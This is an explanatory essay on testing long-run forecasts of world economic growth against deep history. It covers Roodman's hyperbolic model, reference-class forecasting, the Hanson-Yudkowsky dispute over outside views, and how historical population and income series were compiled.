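# Using Deep History to Check Forecasts of Economic Growth and Catastrophe

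## The outside view and the growth forecast it is meant to check

Economists who forecast growth over many decades usually start from current population growth, income growth in the richest countries, and how far poorer countries still have to catch up. A much smaller literature, which goes back to 1960, starts from rough estimates of population and output over thousands of years. Its contributors fit a curve to these estimates and extend it into the future.

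The two methods give incompatible forecasts for the world economy. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) compares them for gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Working from present conditions, Roodman thought it reasonable to expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. Yet the curve he fitted to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 reaches infinity, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. But the curve fits the past closely, so forecasters still have to decide how much weight to give a good fit to 12,000 years of estimates against a forecast that sounds far more sensible.

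### Inside and outside views

The terms for this conflict, the "inside view" and the "outside view", come from the psychology of planning. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. About a year into the work, he asked each member to write down how long the team would need to finish a complete draft, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to think of other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He saw nothing that made this team better than the others and thought it was, if anything, slightly below average. The team set the forecast aside, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

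*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo 1993) uses this story to distinguish two kinds of forecast (the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes it at length). An inside view is based on the particulars of the case, here the team's plan and its progress so far. An outside view sets those particulars aside and looks at how comparable cases turned out. The comparable cases are the reference class, and the spread of their outcomes is the base rate. The expert already knew the base rate, but his estimate was in the same range as everyone else's until Kahneman put the question differently.

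The distinction between inside and outside views is older than those names. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, described "internal" and "external" approaches and gave reasons why the external one should help. (A paper with the same title followed in 1979.) One reason is simple probability. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no union strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one is 65%. People do not calculate this in their heads, and when they add a margin for delays, the new estimate tends to stay too close to the original. Records of finished projects already reflect such mishaps, including those that nobody would have thought to list.

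Another reason is that people make extreme predictions from weak evidence. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps: choose a reference class, estimate its average and spread, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how predictable such cases are, and move the estimate toward the average, moving it further when predictability is lower. Suppose a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when novels of its type average 4,000, and believes that 80% of the time he can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better. That success rate converts to a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so he should keep 60% of the gap between his estimate and the average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. A publisher with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every such novel. The procedure therefore keeps the inside view but weights it by the forecaster's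 skill.

The same reasoning applies to ranges. When researchers asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time, instead of 2% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky suggested starting from the spread of outcomes in the reference class and narrowing it by a factor of √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.4, which would be good for many forecasters, the range is still 92% of its original width.

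The evidence that the outside view improves accuracy is weaker than the method's reputation suggests. Roodman credits Kahneman and Tversky with finding that it does, but their 1977 report offered the procedures as suggestions and stated that nobody had yet evaluated them systematically. Kahneman later wrote, in an excerpt in McKinsey Quarterly, that the accuracy of the outside view in the curriculum case was "surely a fluke". He argued more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far from it. Planners of large projects have gone furthest in adopting the method, though their adoption is not evidence that it improves accuracy. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association encouraged its members in 2005 to use reference classes in addition to their traditional methods.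 Collins, in *The outside view*, lists the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail among the projects whose planners used them.

World growth is also a much harder case than trams or novels. Studies by Murphy and Winkler, which Kahneman and Tversky cite, found meteorologists to be well calibrated, but they make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the result the next. Nobody gets that practice at forecasting centuries ahead. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant base rates, because the outcomes that matter lie in the distant future, and they advised adapting the nearest available distribution to allow for trends. Roodman has to go further, because there is only one world economy and his cases are successive stretches of its history. Some would dispute that this is an outside view at all. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that the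 term's meaning may have widened since it was coined.

In the planning examples, the outside view pulls a bold forecast back toward the average, and Kahneman and Tversky conceded that their method would very rarely predict anything exceptional. With world growth, the outside view gives the bolder forecast. The details of the present case suggest a quiet century, while the historical record, read as one curve, suggests an astonishing one. The finding that planners are too hopeful is therefore no reason to prefer the curve. The planning research supports only the more modest point that people who know a case in detail tend to neglect the record and should at least look at it.

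### The conventional forecast, step by step

The inside view of world growth is based on the fact that output equals population multiplied by output per person. When growth rates are small, the growth rate of output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person, so a forecaster can estimate the two rates separately and add them.

For population growth, Roodman used the high variant of the United Nations' 2019 projections, in which growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. For growth in output per person, he looked to the United States, a frontier economy, meaning one that has long been at or near the highest existing level of technology and income. Output per person there has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, which has multiplied it nearly thirtyfold. Other countries have grown faster, but mostly by adopting techniques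 that the leaders already had. This catch-up growth fades as the gap closes, which happened in Japan. Once it has faded everywhere, output per person worldwide should grow about as fast as it does at the frontier. Adding 1.7% to population growth of 0.7% gives total growth of 2.4% a year. Because the population projection is a high one, 2.5% is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

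Newer projections have lowered every part of this sum. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the current edition in 2026, projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. That is average growth of under 0.4% a year up to the peak and slightly below zero after it. The UN's demographers now put the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. They attribute the change partly to lower fertility than they had expected in some of the largest countries, especially China.

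Population may keep falling after it peaks. In November 2026 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which produces population scenarios for climate research, published an extension of them to the year 2300. In the central scenario, described in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), population peaks around 2080, falls only 2.4% by 2100, and then falls a further 58% over the next two centuries, to about 4.2 billion. The decline over those two centuries would subtract roughly 0.4 percentage points a year from economic growth. The scenarios for 2300 range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion, depending mostly on assumptions about fertility. The central figure therefore deserves little confidence, but it does show how much the conventional picture of growth depends on births.

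The most useful recent source on output is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes long-run scenarios every two or three years. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025) models 139 countries individually and estimates the potential output of each, which is roughly what its workers and capital can produce at their trend levels of employment and efficiency. If policies stay unchanged and the shift to clean energy continues at its recent pace, growth in world potential output falls from about 2.9% a year now to 2.7% in the early 2030s, 2.1% in the early 2040s and around 1.3% in the later part of the century. *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation* (Guillemette, 2025), a summary of the same work, shows a smaller decline in growth per person, from about 2% a year to 1.25% by 2050, after which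 it stays near that level.

In this model, every country's efficiency grows by a common 1% a year, and countries behind the United States also close part of the gap. A country with average scores for rule of law, openness to the world economy and stable inflation closes about 1.3% of the remaining gap each year, and so takes about 53 years to close half of it. The fastest countries close 2.6% a year, and the slowest close none. The fading of catch-up growth is clearest in China, which contributes about 0.9 percentage points of world growth today, almost a third of the total, but nothing by the late 2050s. Climate damage grows a little each year and reduces world output by nearly 9% by 2100, or by 36% if damages are at the high end of recent estimates.

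Guillemette warns against treating these scenarios as predictions. The common 1% is an assumption based on the average performance of the advanced G20 economies over the past 30 years or so, and it stays fixed until 2100. Because the model holds the rate of technical progress constant, it cannot produce a lasting acceleration from new technology. Roodman's 1.7% is also an extrapolation, though from a longer record. The inside view therefore does rely on history, but only on a short, recent part of it. Growth has also slowed during that period. Cormann (2025), in *Resilient growth but with increasing fragilities*, puts potential growth per person across the OECD's member countries at 1.4% a year, down from around 2.2% in the late 1990s.

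The gap between the two views has widened since 2020. Roodman compared his curve with growth of 2.5% or less, and the OECD's central path for the second half of the century is about half that rate.

### Growth rates, doubling times and explosive growth

Small differences in growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year doubles over a constant interval. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate interval in years. At 2% a year, an economy of size 100 reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential even when it is slow, although people often use the word to mean "very fast". An economy that grows exponentially at 0.1% a year takes about 700 years to double.

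In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If an economy of size 100 grows at 1% a year, and its growth rate stays proportional to its size, it will grow at 2% a year when it reaches 200 and 4% when it reaches 400. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, and the third 12.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fits within 100 years. The economy therefore passes every finite size before year 100, when the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call this case hyperbolic growth.

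Rising growth rates do not always lead to infinite output at a finite date. If the annual growth rate rises by one percentage point with each doubling (1%, 2%, 3%, 4%), the doubling times shrink to roughly 70, 35, 23 and 17 years, and their sum has no upper limit. The economy therefore grows ever faster but remains finite at every date. Roodman points out that a model of population and technology published by the demographer Ronald Lee in 1988 has solutions that behave this way. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy, which has to be determined from historical data.

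Even with poor data, it is hard to doubt that world output has grown superexponentially over the very long run. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to Roodman's paper, puts output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. That is between 15 and 16 doublings in 12,000 years. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken close to 800 years, but the most recent took 19, from 2000 to 2019. This comparison would change little even if the early figures were off by a factor of several. It does not show that growth is still accelerating, and because it relies on a long-run average, it cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few sudden jumps.

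A forecaster can expect growth to accelerate without expecting it to become infinite. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the funder where Roodman also worked, defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. This is a finite threshold that later writers can test. In the hyperbolic example above, growth reaches 30% when the economy is 30 times its starting size, a little over three years before the formula breaks down. An economy could cross the threshold and then level off, so a forecast of explosive growth can be right even though the curve behind it must fail at some point.

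| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 54 years | OECD scenario for the later part of this century |
| 2.5% | 28 years | Upper end of the conventional forecast in 2020 |
| 2.9% | 24 years | OECD estimate of current potential growth |
| 3.7% | 19 years | Average for 2000 to 2019 implied by Roodman's figures |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Threshold for explosive growth |

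Output grows about twelvefold in a century at 2.5% annual growth, and almost fourteenfold in a decade at 30%. Governments use long-run projections to judge whether pensions and health care are affordable, and assuming the wrong one of these two rates would outweigh every other error in the calculation.

The downside is as large, because Roodman argues that a system that grows faster the bigger it gets is unstable. Output might surge, with artificial intelligence the most plausible cause, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. His list of possible shocks also includes nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic. The conventional forecast, in which growth slowly converges on a steady rate, leaves little room for such surges or collapses. Open Philanthropy published Roodman's work while it was deciding how much to give to pandemic preparedness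 and AI safety. For that decision, the chance of leaving the steady path matters more than the exact rate of growth along it.

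## Choosing which past to compare with

World output since 10,000 BCE is a single series with no built-in division into cases. To use it as a reference class, a forecaster has to decide how far back to start, whether to track output, population or income per person, and whether the chance of a change builds up with each year or with each doubling of the economy. Changing the starting date or switching between years and doublings can change the answer more than tenfold.

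### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old woman will die within ten years. She smokes, she cycles to work, and both her parents lived past 90. Smokers, cyclists and people with long-lived parents have different death rates at her age, and all three rates may be accurate. The insurer could look only at smoking cyclists with long-lived parents, who resemble her more closely, but there are fewer of them. If the insurer kept adding details, the group would eventually include only her.

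Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that an event can be classified in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat the problem as an objection to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the main rival theories, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. So even a forecaster who calls 30% a personal degree of belief must defend the choice of past cases if the belief rests on them.

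*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes finding one probability for one individual from making many such predictions at once. Having many predictions to make, as an insurer does, makes the task easier, but statistics alone cannot settle a single case, such as a forecast of world growth to 2100.

### Time span and variable

The simplest base rate for growth is an average, which depends heavily on the starting date. In Roodman's series, GWP rises from $5.3 trillion in 1950 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, a 13.8-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 13.8 is 2.63, and dividing that by 69 years gives continuous growth of 3.8% a year. Earlier starting dates give much lower rates. The last column of the table shows how far output would rise between 2019 and 2100 if each average continued.

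| Start of period | GWP at start (billion 1990 dollars) | Average growth to 2019 | Doubling time | Growth by 2100 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5,318 | 3.8% | 18 years | 22-fold |
| 1820 | 741 | 2.3% | 30 years | 6.5-fold |
| 1 CE | 78.4 | 0.34% | about 200 years | 1.3-fold |
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.09% | about 780 years | 1.07-fold |

The averages differ so much because the years since 1820, less than 2% of the full period, contain 6.6 of its 15.5 doublings. An average over all 12,000 years gives nearly all its weight to the millennia before 1820, when output grew very slowly.

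Nobody proposes 0.09%, the average over 12,000 years, as a forecast for this century. Roodman projects explosive growth from the same 12,000 years because he estimates how the growth rate varied with the size of the economy, rather than averaging over the whole period. The slow millennia then serve as evidence about small economies, and they inform a forecast for a large one by helping to estimate the slope of that relationship. The drawback is that today's economy is larger than any in the record, so the forecast always lies beyond the data. A long time span therefore favours stagnation if the forecaster treats all years as alike, but acceleration if the forecaster takes the size of the economy into account.

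Roodman had estimates going back to 1 million BCE but started in 10,000 BCE for two reasons. All the early figures are rough, but the older ones are especially conjectural. He also suspects that growth worked differently before language evolved, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Until then, he suggests, a better handaxe may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever made it. The spacing of the data also affects his median explosion year, which is 2047 with figures for every tenth year after 1950 and 2073 with annual figures. He mildly prefers the wider spacing because annual data may add short-lived dips and recoveries to a record that otherwise shows only long-run change.

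Roodman chose gross world product (GWP) over population because he regards output as the better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. For most of the record, the two grew at similar rates. Between 1 CE and 1820, population growth accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in his GWP series, and output per person rose only from $467 to $712. Since 1820, it has accounted for well under half. A doubling of output in antiquity mostly meant twice as many people living about as poorly as before, so it is a doubtful comparison for an economy whose output grows mainly because each person produces more.

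The variables also show different recent trends. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, has since fallen by half, so the acceleration in population has already ended. Growth in output has slowed less. In Roodman's model, using population instead of GWP moves the median explosion year from 2047 to 2175.

### Which clock to use

To see how often growth shifts to a much faster rate, one can count the great accelerations, since averages do not show them. The usual list for the past 12,000 years has two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The arithmetic that follows illustrates how much the result depends on the way time is measured, and is not a forecast.

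Measured in calendar years, two accelerations in 12,000 years is a rate of one per 6,000 years. There are 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, so the expected number of further accelerations is 74/6,000, or about 0.012. The chance of at least one is about 1%.

If time is measured in doublings of output, the same two accelerations occurred in 15.5 doublings, or 0.129 per doubling. At 2.5% growth, output doubles about 2.7 more times by 2100, so the expected number of accelerations is 0.348. If accelerations arrive independently at a constant rate per doubling, the chance of at least one by 2100 is 1 − e^(−0.348), or about 29%.

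The two calculations use the same history but make different assumptions about what brings an acceleration closer. If accelerations depend on something unrelated to the size of the economy, such as a rare accident of climate or politics, it is natural to measure the past in years. If they depend on the people and resources devoted to trying new things, output is a better measure, and a modern decade contains the same number of chances for an acceleration as many centuries of antiquity. Choosing between years and output therefore requires a judgment about causes, which is the kind of judgment an outside view was supposed to avoid.

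Both results also depend on further assumptions:

- The growth rate to 2100 matters on the doubling clock. The 2.5% used here is the upper end of the conventional forecast. If growth averages 1.6%, roughly what the OECD's central path implies, output doubles only 1.7 times and the chance falls to 20%.
- Two events say little about a rate. The usual 95% range for a count of two runs from about an eighth of the estimated rate to 3.6 times that rate. The calendar estimate then spans 0.15% to 4.4%, and the doubling estimate 4% to just over 70%.
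- Farming began near the start of the chosen window. Someone who starts the count in 5000 BCE and dates the farming revolution earlier has one event left. The calendar estimate stays at about 1%, but the doubling estimate drops to 16%.
- The count itself is a matter of interpretation. GWP grew at 0.8% a year from 1820 to 1870 and at 4.8% from 1950 to 1973, which one could call a third acceleration. On Roodman's preferred graph, by contrast, both revolutions shrink to ripples on a smooth climb, and there are no separate events to count.

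The same issue arises in forecasts of technology, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson asked how likely AGI would have seemed to someone who knew only that it did not yet exist and how much effort had gone into it since 1956. His figures describe what that person could have concluded at the time, so they are not current estimates.

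Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from a run of trials. The rule initially treats every success rate as equally likely. After 64 years without success, it gives a 16/81 chance of success in the next 16 years, or about 20%. Davidson rejected this estimate because the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. He replaced that 50% with 1/300, which he chose by considering classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build. This changes the estimate to 16/379, or about 4%.

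Davidson then varied what counts as a trial. *Grokking semi informative priors*, an explanation of the method by the AI research group Epoch AI, lists his three definitions: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and a 1% increase in the most computing power ever used to develop an AI system. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% by calendar year, 8% by researcher-years and 15% by computing power. Most of the difference comes from the rapid growth of researchers and computing power, which produces many more trials in the same 16 years, but some arises because the 15% estimate also gives half its weight to a later starting date.

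### The dispute over outside views

If so much depends on choices like these, how much authority does an outside view have? The fullest argument about this concerned machine intelligence, and growth history was among the main evidence. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the past can reasonably be seen as a series of abrupt transitions that came with little warning. Elsewhere that year he listed perhaps four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. After each, growth settled into a faster steady rate, and he extrapolated to a next phase in which the economy doubles every week or two.

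Hanson expected resistance. People rely too heavily on inside views, he wrote, partly because inside views show off their knowledge, and they defend the habit by explaining why the present case is exceptional. He gave the example of the dotcom boom, when people claimed that the old rules no longer applied. He asked readers to keep an open mind about such arguments, "but a wary open mind". His caution makes sense because every case looks exceptional to someone who knows it well. The members of Kahneman's curriculum team, for example, presumably had good reasons to think they would finish their textbook faster than other teams had.

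The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted the experiments behind the outside view but pointed out that they tested familiar kinds of tasks. In one, students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. A forecaster in that case has many past results from similar students doing similar tasks. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing balls from one barrel, because the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces produce them all. He saw no comparable set of past cases for self-improving AI, so he didn't think naming a reference class was a reason to stop considering other evidence.

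Yudkowsky also showed how easy it is to come up with more reference classes. Another writer had grouped belief in a technological "Singularity" with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had used growth transitions. Yudkowsky proposed a third class, the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggested that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. The three classes support incompatible forecasts, and whatever happens, someone can claim afterwards that the right class was obvious. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis".

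The class of great accelerations passes the similarity half of Yudkowsky's barrel test but fails on numbers. By Hanson's figures, farming cut the doubling time from 230,000 years to 860, and industry cut it from 860 to 58 at first and later to about 15. Those two changes are so unlike each other that a third could differ greatly from both and still be no odder than they are. But two or three such varied cases provide very little evidence about what others might be like. Yudkowsky's alternative was to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions. This reflects the uncertainty, but such reasoning has no long record of successful forecasts over decades either.

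Hanson replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had misdescribed him. He said he had engaged with the AI arguments at length and had never claimed that one extrapolation settled the question. He also saw the outside and inside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features whose usefulness is widely known, and inside views on hidden features and longer chains of inference. Hanson thought what mattered was how well grounded the chosen concepts are, and that "intelligence" and "self-improving" needed a track record before anyone relied on them. Yudkowsky countered that saying "my class is closer to the surface than yours" does not win the argument.

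The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later criticized the term "outside view" itself. He had noticed people, himself included, using it for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known AI forecast appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He complained that people were extending the good reputation of reference class forecasting, which rests on experiments, to methods those experiments never tested. He recommended dropping both terms and naming the method instead. Others objected that the terms still mark a real difference and that saying "an" outside view instead of "the" outside view would be enough.

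Kokotajlo's advice is useful here even to people who keep using the terms he suggests dropping. The two past accelerations form a very small reference class. Roodman's curve is closer to trend extrapolation, so its credibility depends on how well it fits and predicts growth.

Roodman claims less for the outside view than some of its defenders do. He writes that investigating an outside view does not mean presuming it should dominate. He also doesn't think a forecaster must merge the inside and outside views by formula, since the "informal friction" between them is often more useful. But anyone who dismisses the long record because the modern economy is different is proposing a complete break in history, and he thinks that claim needs an argument.

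### Choosing and reporting several classes

In practice, forecasters should use several reference classes and show how each one works. They should write down the question and the candidate classes before calculating anything, because a class they choose after seeing its result adds nothing to the opinion that led them to choose it. For growth, this means deciding in advance what counts as an acceleration and whether the speed-up after 1950 qualifies.

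Each class then needs a plain description. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the future. "Two periods, thousands of years apart, in which world output began to grow much faster" is more informative than "the base rate of growth revolutions", though it sounds less authoritative. The track records Hanson asked for should accompany the description.

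Reference classes that share data should not count as independent evidence. GWP and population show similar patterns in the distant past largely because early GWP is mostly an estimate of population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person. Counting time in calendar years and counting it in doublings, however, reflect different ideas about causes, so both are worth keeping.

Past performance can help to set the weights. Davidson gave each of his clocks a starting weight and then adjusted it according to how probable that clock had made the observed outcome. We can illustrate this method with the two clocks for growth. In 1700, with one acceleration on record, the chance of another by 1820 was about 1% on the calendar clock and nearly 3% on the doubling clock, assuming growth continued at the previous century's rate. The industrial revolution therefore favours the doubling clock by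 2.7 to 1. From 1820 to 2019, output doubled 6.6 more times without a further acceleration, if we count only two accelerations in all. The probability of that outcome was 97% on the calendar clock and 22% on the doubling clock. Together, the two periods favour the calendar clock by about 1.6 to 1. If the clocks start with equal weights, the calendar clock ends with 62% and the doubling clock with 38%, and the blended chance of an acceleration by 2100 is about 12%. If the speed-up after 1950 counts as a third acceleration, the evidence strongly favours the doubling clock instead.

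A blend this fragile can hide the disagreement behind it, so the separate results should appear next to it with their conditions. Here, the chance of an acceleration by 2100 is about 1% if accelerations arrive at a constant rate per year, and about 29% if they arrive at a constant rate per doubling of output and output grows by 2.5% a year. Both estimates are based on only two past events.

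## Assembling a record of world output

Averages over 12,000 years and counts of doublings both depend on a series of GWP estimates, most of which are for years before governments began to compile GDP in the 1930s. For those years, economists multiply estimates of population and average income. For 1 CE, an estimated 168 million people with an average income of $467 a year, in 1990 dollars, gives a GWP of $78.4 billion.

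The table gives selected years from the series Roodman assembled. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rises 42-fold, while income per person rises by only 17%. Many of the income figures, including all those before 1 CE, are assumptions or interpolations.

| Year | Population (million) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billion 1990 dollars) | Origin of the income figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
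| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 400 | 0.05 | Assumed subsistence |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.60 | Assumed subsistence |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.02 | Interpolation |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22.2 | Interpolation |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | Maddison |
| 1000 CE | 265 | 453 | 120 | Maddison |
| 1300 CE | 360 | 551 | 198 | Interpolation |
| 1400 CE | 350 | 541 | 190 | Interpolation |
| 1500 CE | 438 | 625 | 274 | Maddison, with later revisions |
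| 1820 CE | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | Maddison, with later revisions |
| 2019 CE | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | Maddison, extended with IMF growth rates |

### Population before censuses

The population figures for the earliest dates come from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by Edward Deevey. Deevey multiplied the area that early humans occupied by a plausible population density. For 300,000 BCE, 85 million square kilometres at 0.012 people per square kilometre gives about 1 million people. He put the population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The economist Michael Kremer adopted these numbers in a 1993 paper on population and technology, and Roodman kept them because he found nothing clearly better. One alternative figure came from a genetic study, but genetic data indicate the size of the breeding group from which people today descend, which can be much smaller than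 the total population at the time. Another, from 1984, seems to contain an error, because its stated area and density multiply to 9.65 million people but it gives the total as 0.5 million.

For 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, Roodman and Kremer both relied on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Its estimate for the end of the last ice age starts from the population density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. McEvedy and Jones gave *Homo erectus* a tenth of that density, because early humans ate a good deal of meat and animals higher up the food chain have less energy available per unit of land. They assumed that a quarter of the species' 68-million-square-kilometre range was habitable, which yields a population of 1.7 million. Later humans roughly doubled their territory by spreading into the far north, Australia and the Americas, and the climate improved, so McEvedy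 and Jones concluded that the total was nearing 4 million by 10,000 BCE. The densities of modern foragers, especially Aboriginal Australians, gave this estimate some support, but *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry, 2023) cites the gorilla argument as an example of a highly questionable inference.

The population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE rest on even less evidence. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that Kremer's figures for this period derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. Garfinkel's summary does not identify the paragraph, but one in the *Atlas* fits the description, and the book's country graphs begin only in 400 BCE. In that paragraph, McEvedy and Jones describe sluggish growth until 5000 BCE, a gain of nearly 50% over the next thousand years, a doubling in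 each of the three millennia after that, and then a doubling in 500 years. Applied to a starting population of 5 million, these rates give 7.5, 15, 30, 60 and 120 million. Kremer and Roodman use 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. Anyone who fits a curve to those points will find acceleration, because McEvedy and Jones had already described population growth as accelerating.

For dates after 400 BCE, the *Atlas* gives population estimates country by country, many of them based on analogy. Population doubled between 1000 and 1300 in most European countries with usable evidence, and McEvedy and Jones took this as strong evidence that it doubled in the others too. They wrote that there was nothing on which to base a calculation for the Maghreb before the 19th century, but still gave earlier figures. They called the hypotheses of historical demography untestable and acknowledged that they had occasionally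 pulled numbers out of the sky.

McEvedy and Jones's most consequential choice is their estimate of world population in 1 CE. Five earlier estimates, which they quote from the demographer John Durand, run from 256 million to at least 300 million, but they preferred 170 million. Their main reason was their own study of the Roman world, where they thought the case against high numbers had become very strong. They also argued that the lower figure fits better on the exponentially rising curve that "everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". That argument is reasonable for estimating the population at a single date, but it causes a problem when an economist later uses the number to find out what kind of curve population followed, because the number was chosen partly to fit an exponential one.

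Roodman notes that published population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but he attributes the consensus to authors copying and adjusting earlier figures. Newberry found that Kremer, Angus Maddison and the HYDE database all took figures from McEvedy and Jones, who relied on estimates from decades earlier, especially a 1948 work by Russell. Jean-Noël Biraben, who is also often cited, explained that he had collected published figures, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past. Newberry could not find the source of the United Nations' 1999 figures for years before 1950. For some dates, estimates still differ widely. In a comparison by the U.S. Census Bureau, they range from 170 to 400 million for 1 CE and from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE.

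HYDE is a database of past population and land use, built for climate modelling, that reaches back to 10,000 BCE. Newberry judged its 2017 release, HYDE 3.2, slightly better than the other available population series, mainly because its modern data are better. For earlier periods he found it almost identical to McEvedy and Jones. Roodman declined to use its population figures because they include values interpolated at regular intervals. For example, filling in each century between estimates for 1000 and 1500 along a smooth line turns two observations into six and makes growth look steadier than the evidence supports.

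### Income before national accounts

Nearly everyone starts with the income estimates of Maddison, a British economist who spent his career extending national accounts into the past. He estimated average world income for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and in more detail after that. He used "international" dollars, converting currencies at rates that equalise what money buys instead of at market exchange rates.

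After Maddison died in 2010, researchers at the University of Groningen continued his work as the Maddison Project. The latest release, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. For 13 countries, its income series start centuries before the industrial revolution. According to the Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), these long series show pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only after that year.

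The new country series have improved the world totals less. Newberry found no sound way to add up the Maddison Project's regional figures for early dates, because the regions do not seem to cover the whole world. Roodman therefore used the 2010 version of Maddison's own world figures and added the Project's revisions for Western Europe. Our World in Data, where many readers first encounter the subject, also combines World Bank data from 1990 onwards with growth rates from the Maddison Project back to 1820 and Maddison's older database for earlier years.

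An essay in the magazine Asterisk traces all of the Project's figures for 1 CE to a 2009 paper on the Roman economy by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. They had one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt for the century from about 50 to 150 CE, and for unskilled wages they had two groups of papyri and a price edict from 301. From this limited evidence they estimated that the average inhabitant of the empire consumed the equivalent of 680 kilograms of wheat a year. If subsistence is 390 kilograms, and 390 kilograms is worth $400, the average income comes to about $700. The dollar figure is therefore a multiple of subsistence, so any percentage error in the $400 produces the same percentage error in the average income.

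The economic historian Gregory Clark reviewed Maddison's work in 2009 and called the estimates before 1820 fictions, "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". He thought the medieval incomes looked far too low, since English labourers in the 1440s earned several times what they needed to subsist. In response, the Project replaced the British figures in 2015 with new ones by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues. Other revisions also raise early incomes. Felice, in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports that European income in 1500 was above $1,000, where Maddison had $771. If so, Europe grew faster before 1500 than Maddison thought, and more slowly from 1500 to 1800.

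These corrections change estimates of world output only modestly. Maddison put average world income in 1500 at $566, and the Western European revisions raise it by 10%, to $625, in Roodman's series. Clark was right that the income estimates have little direct evidence behind them, but the possible error is limited. People who earned much less than subsistence would have died, and before 1820 no large part of the world was many times richer than that. Population estimates have no lower limit that close to them, so they could be further off.

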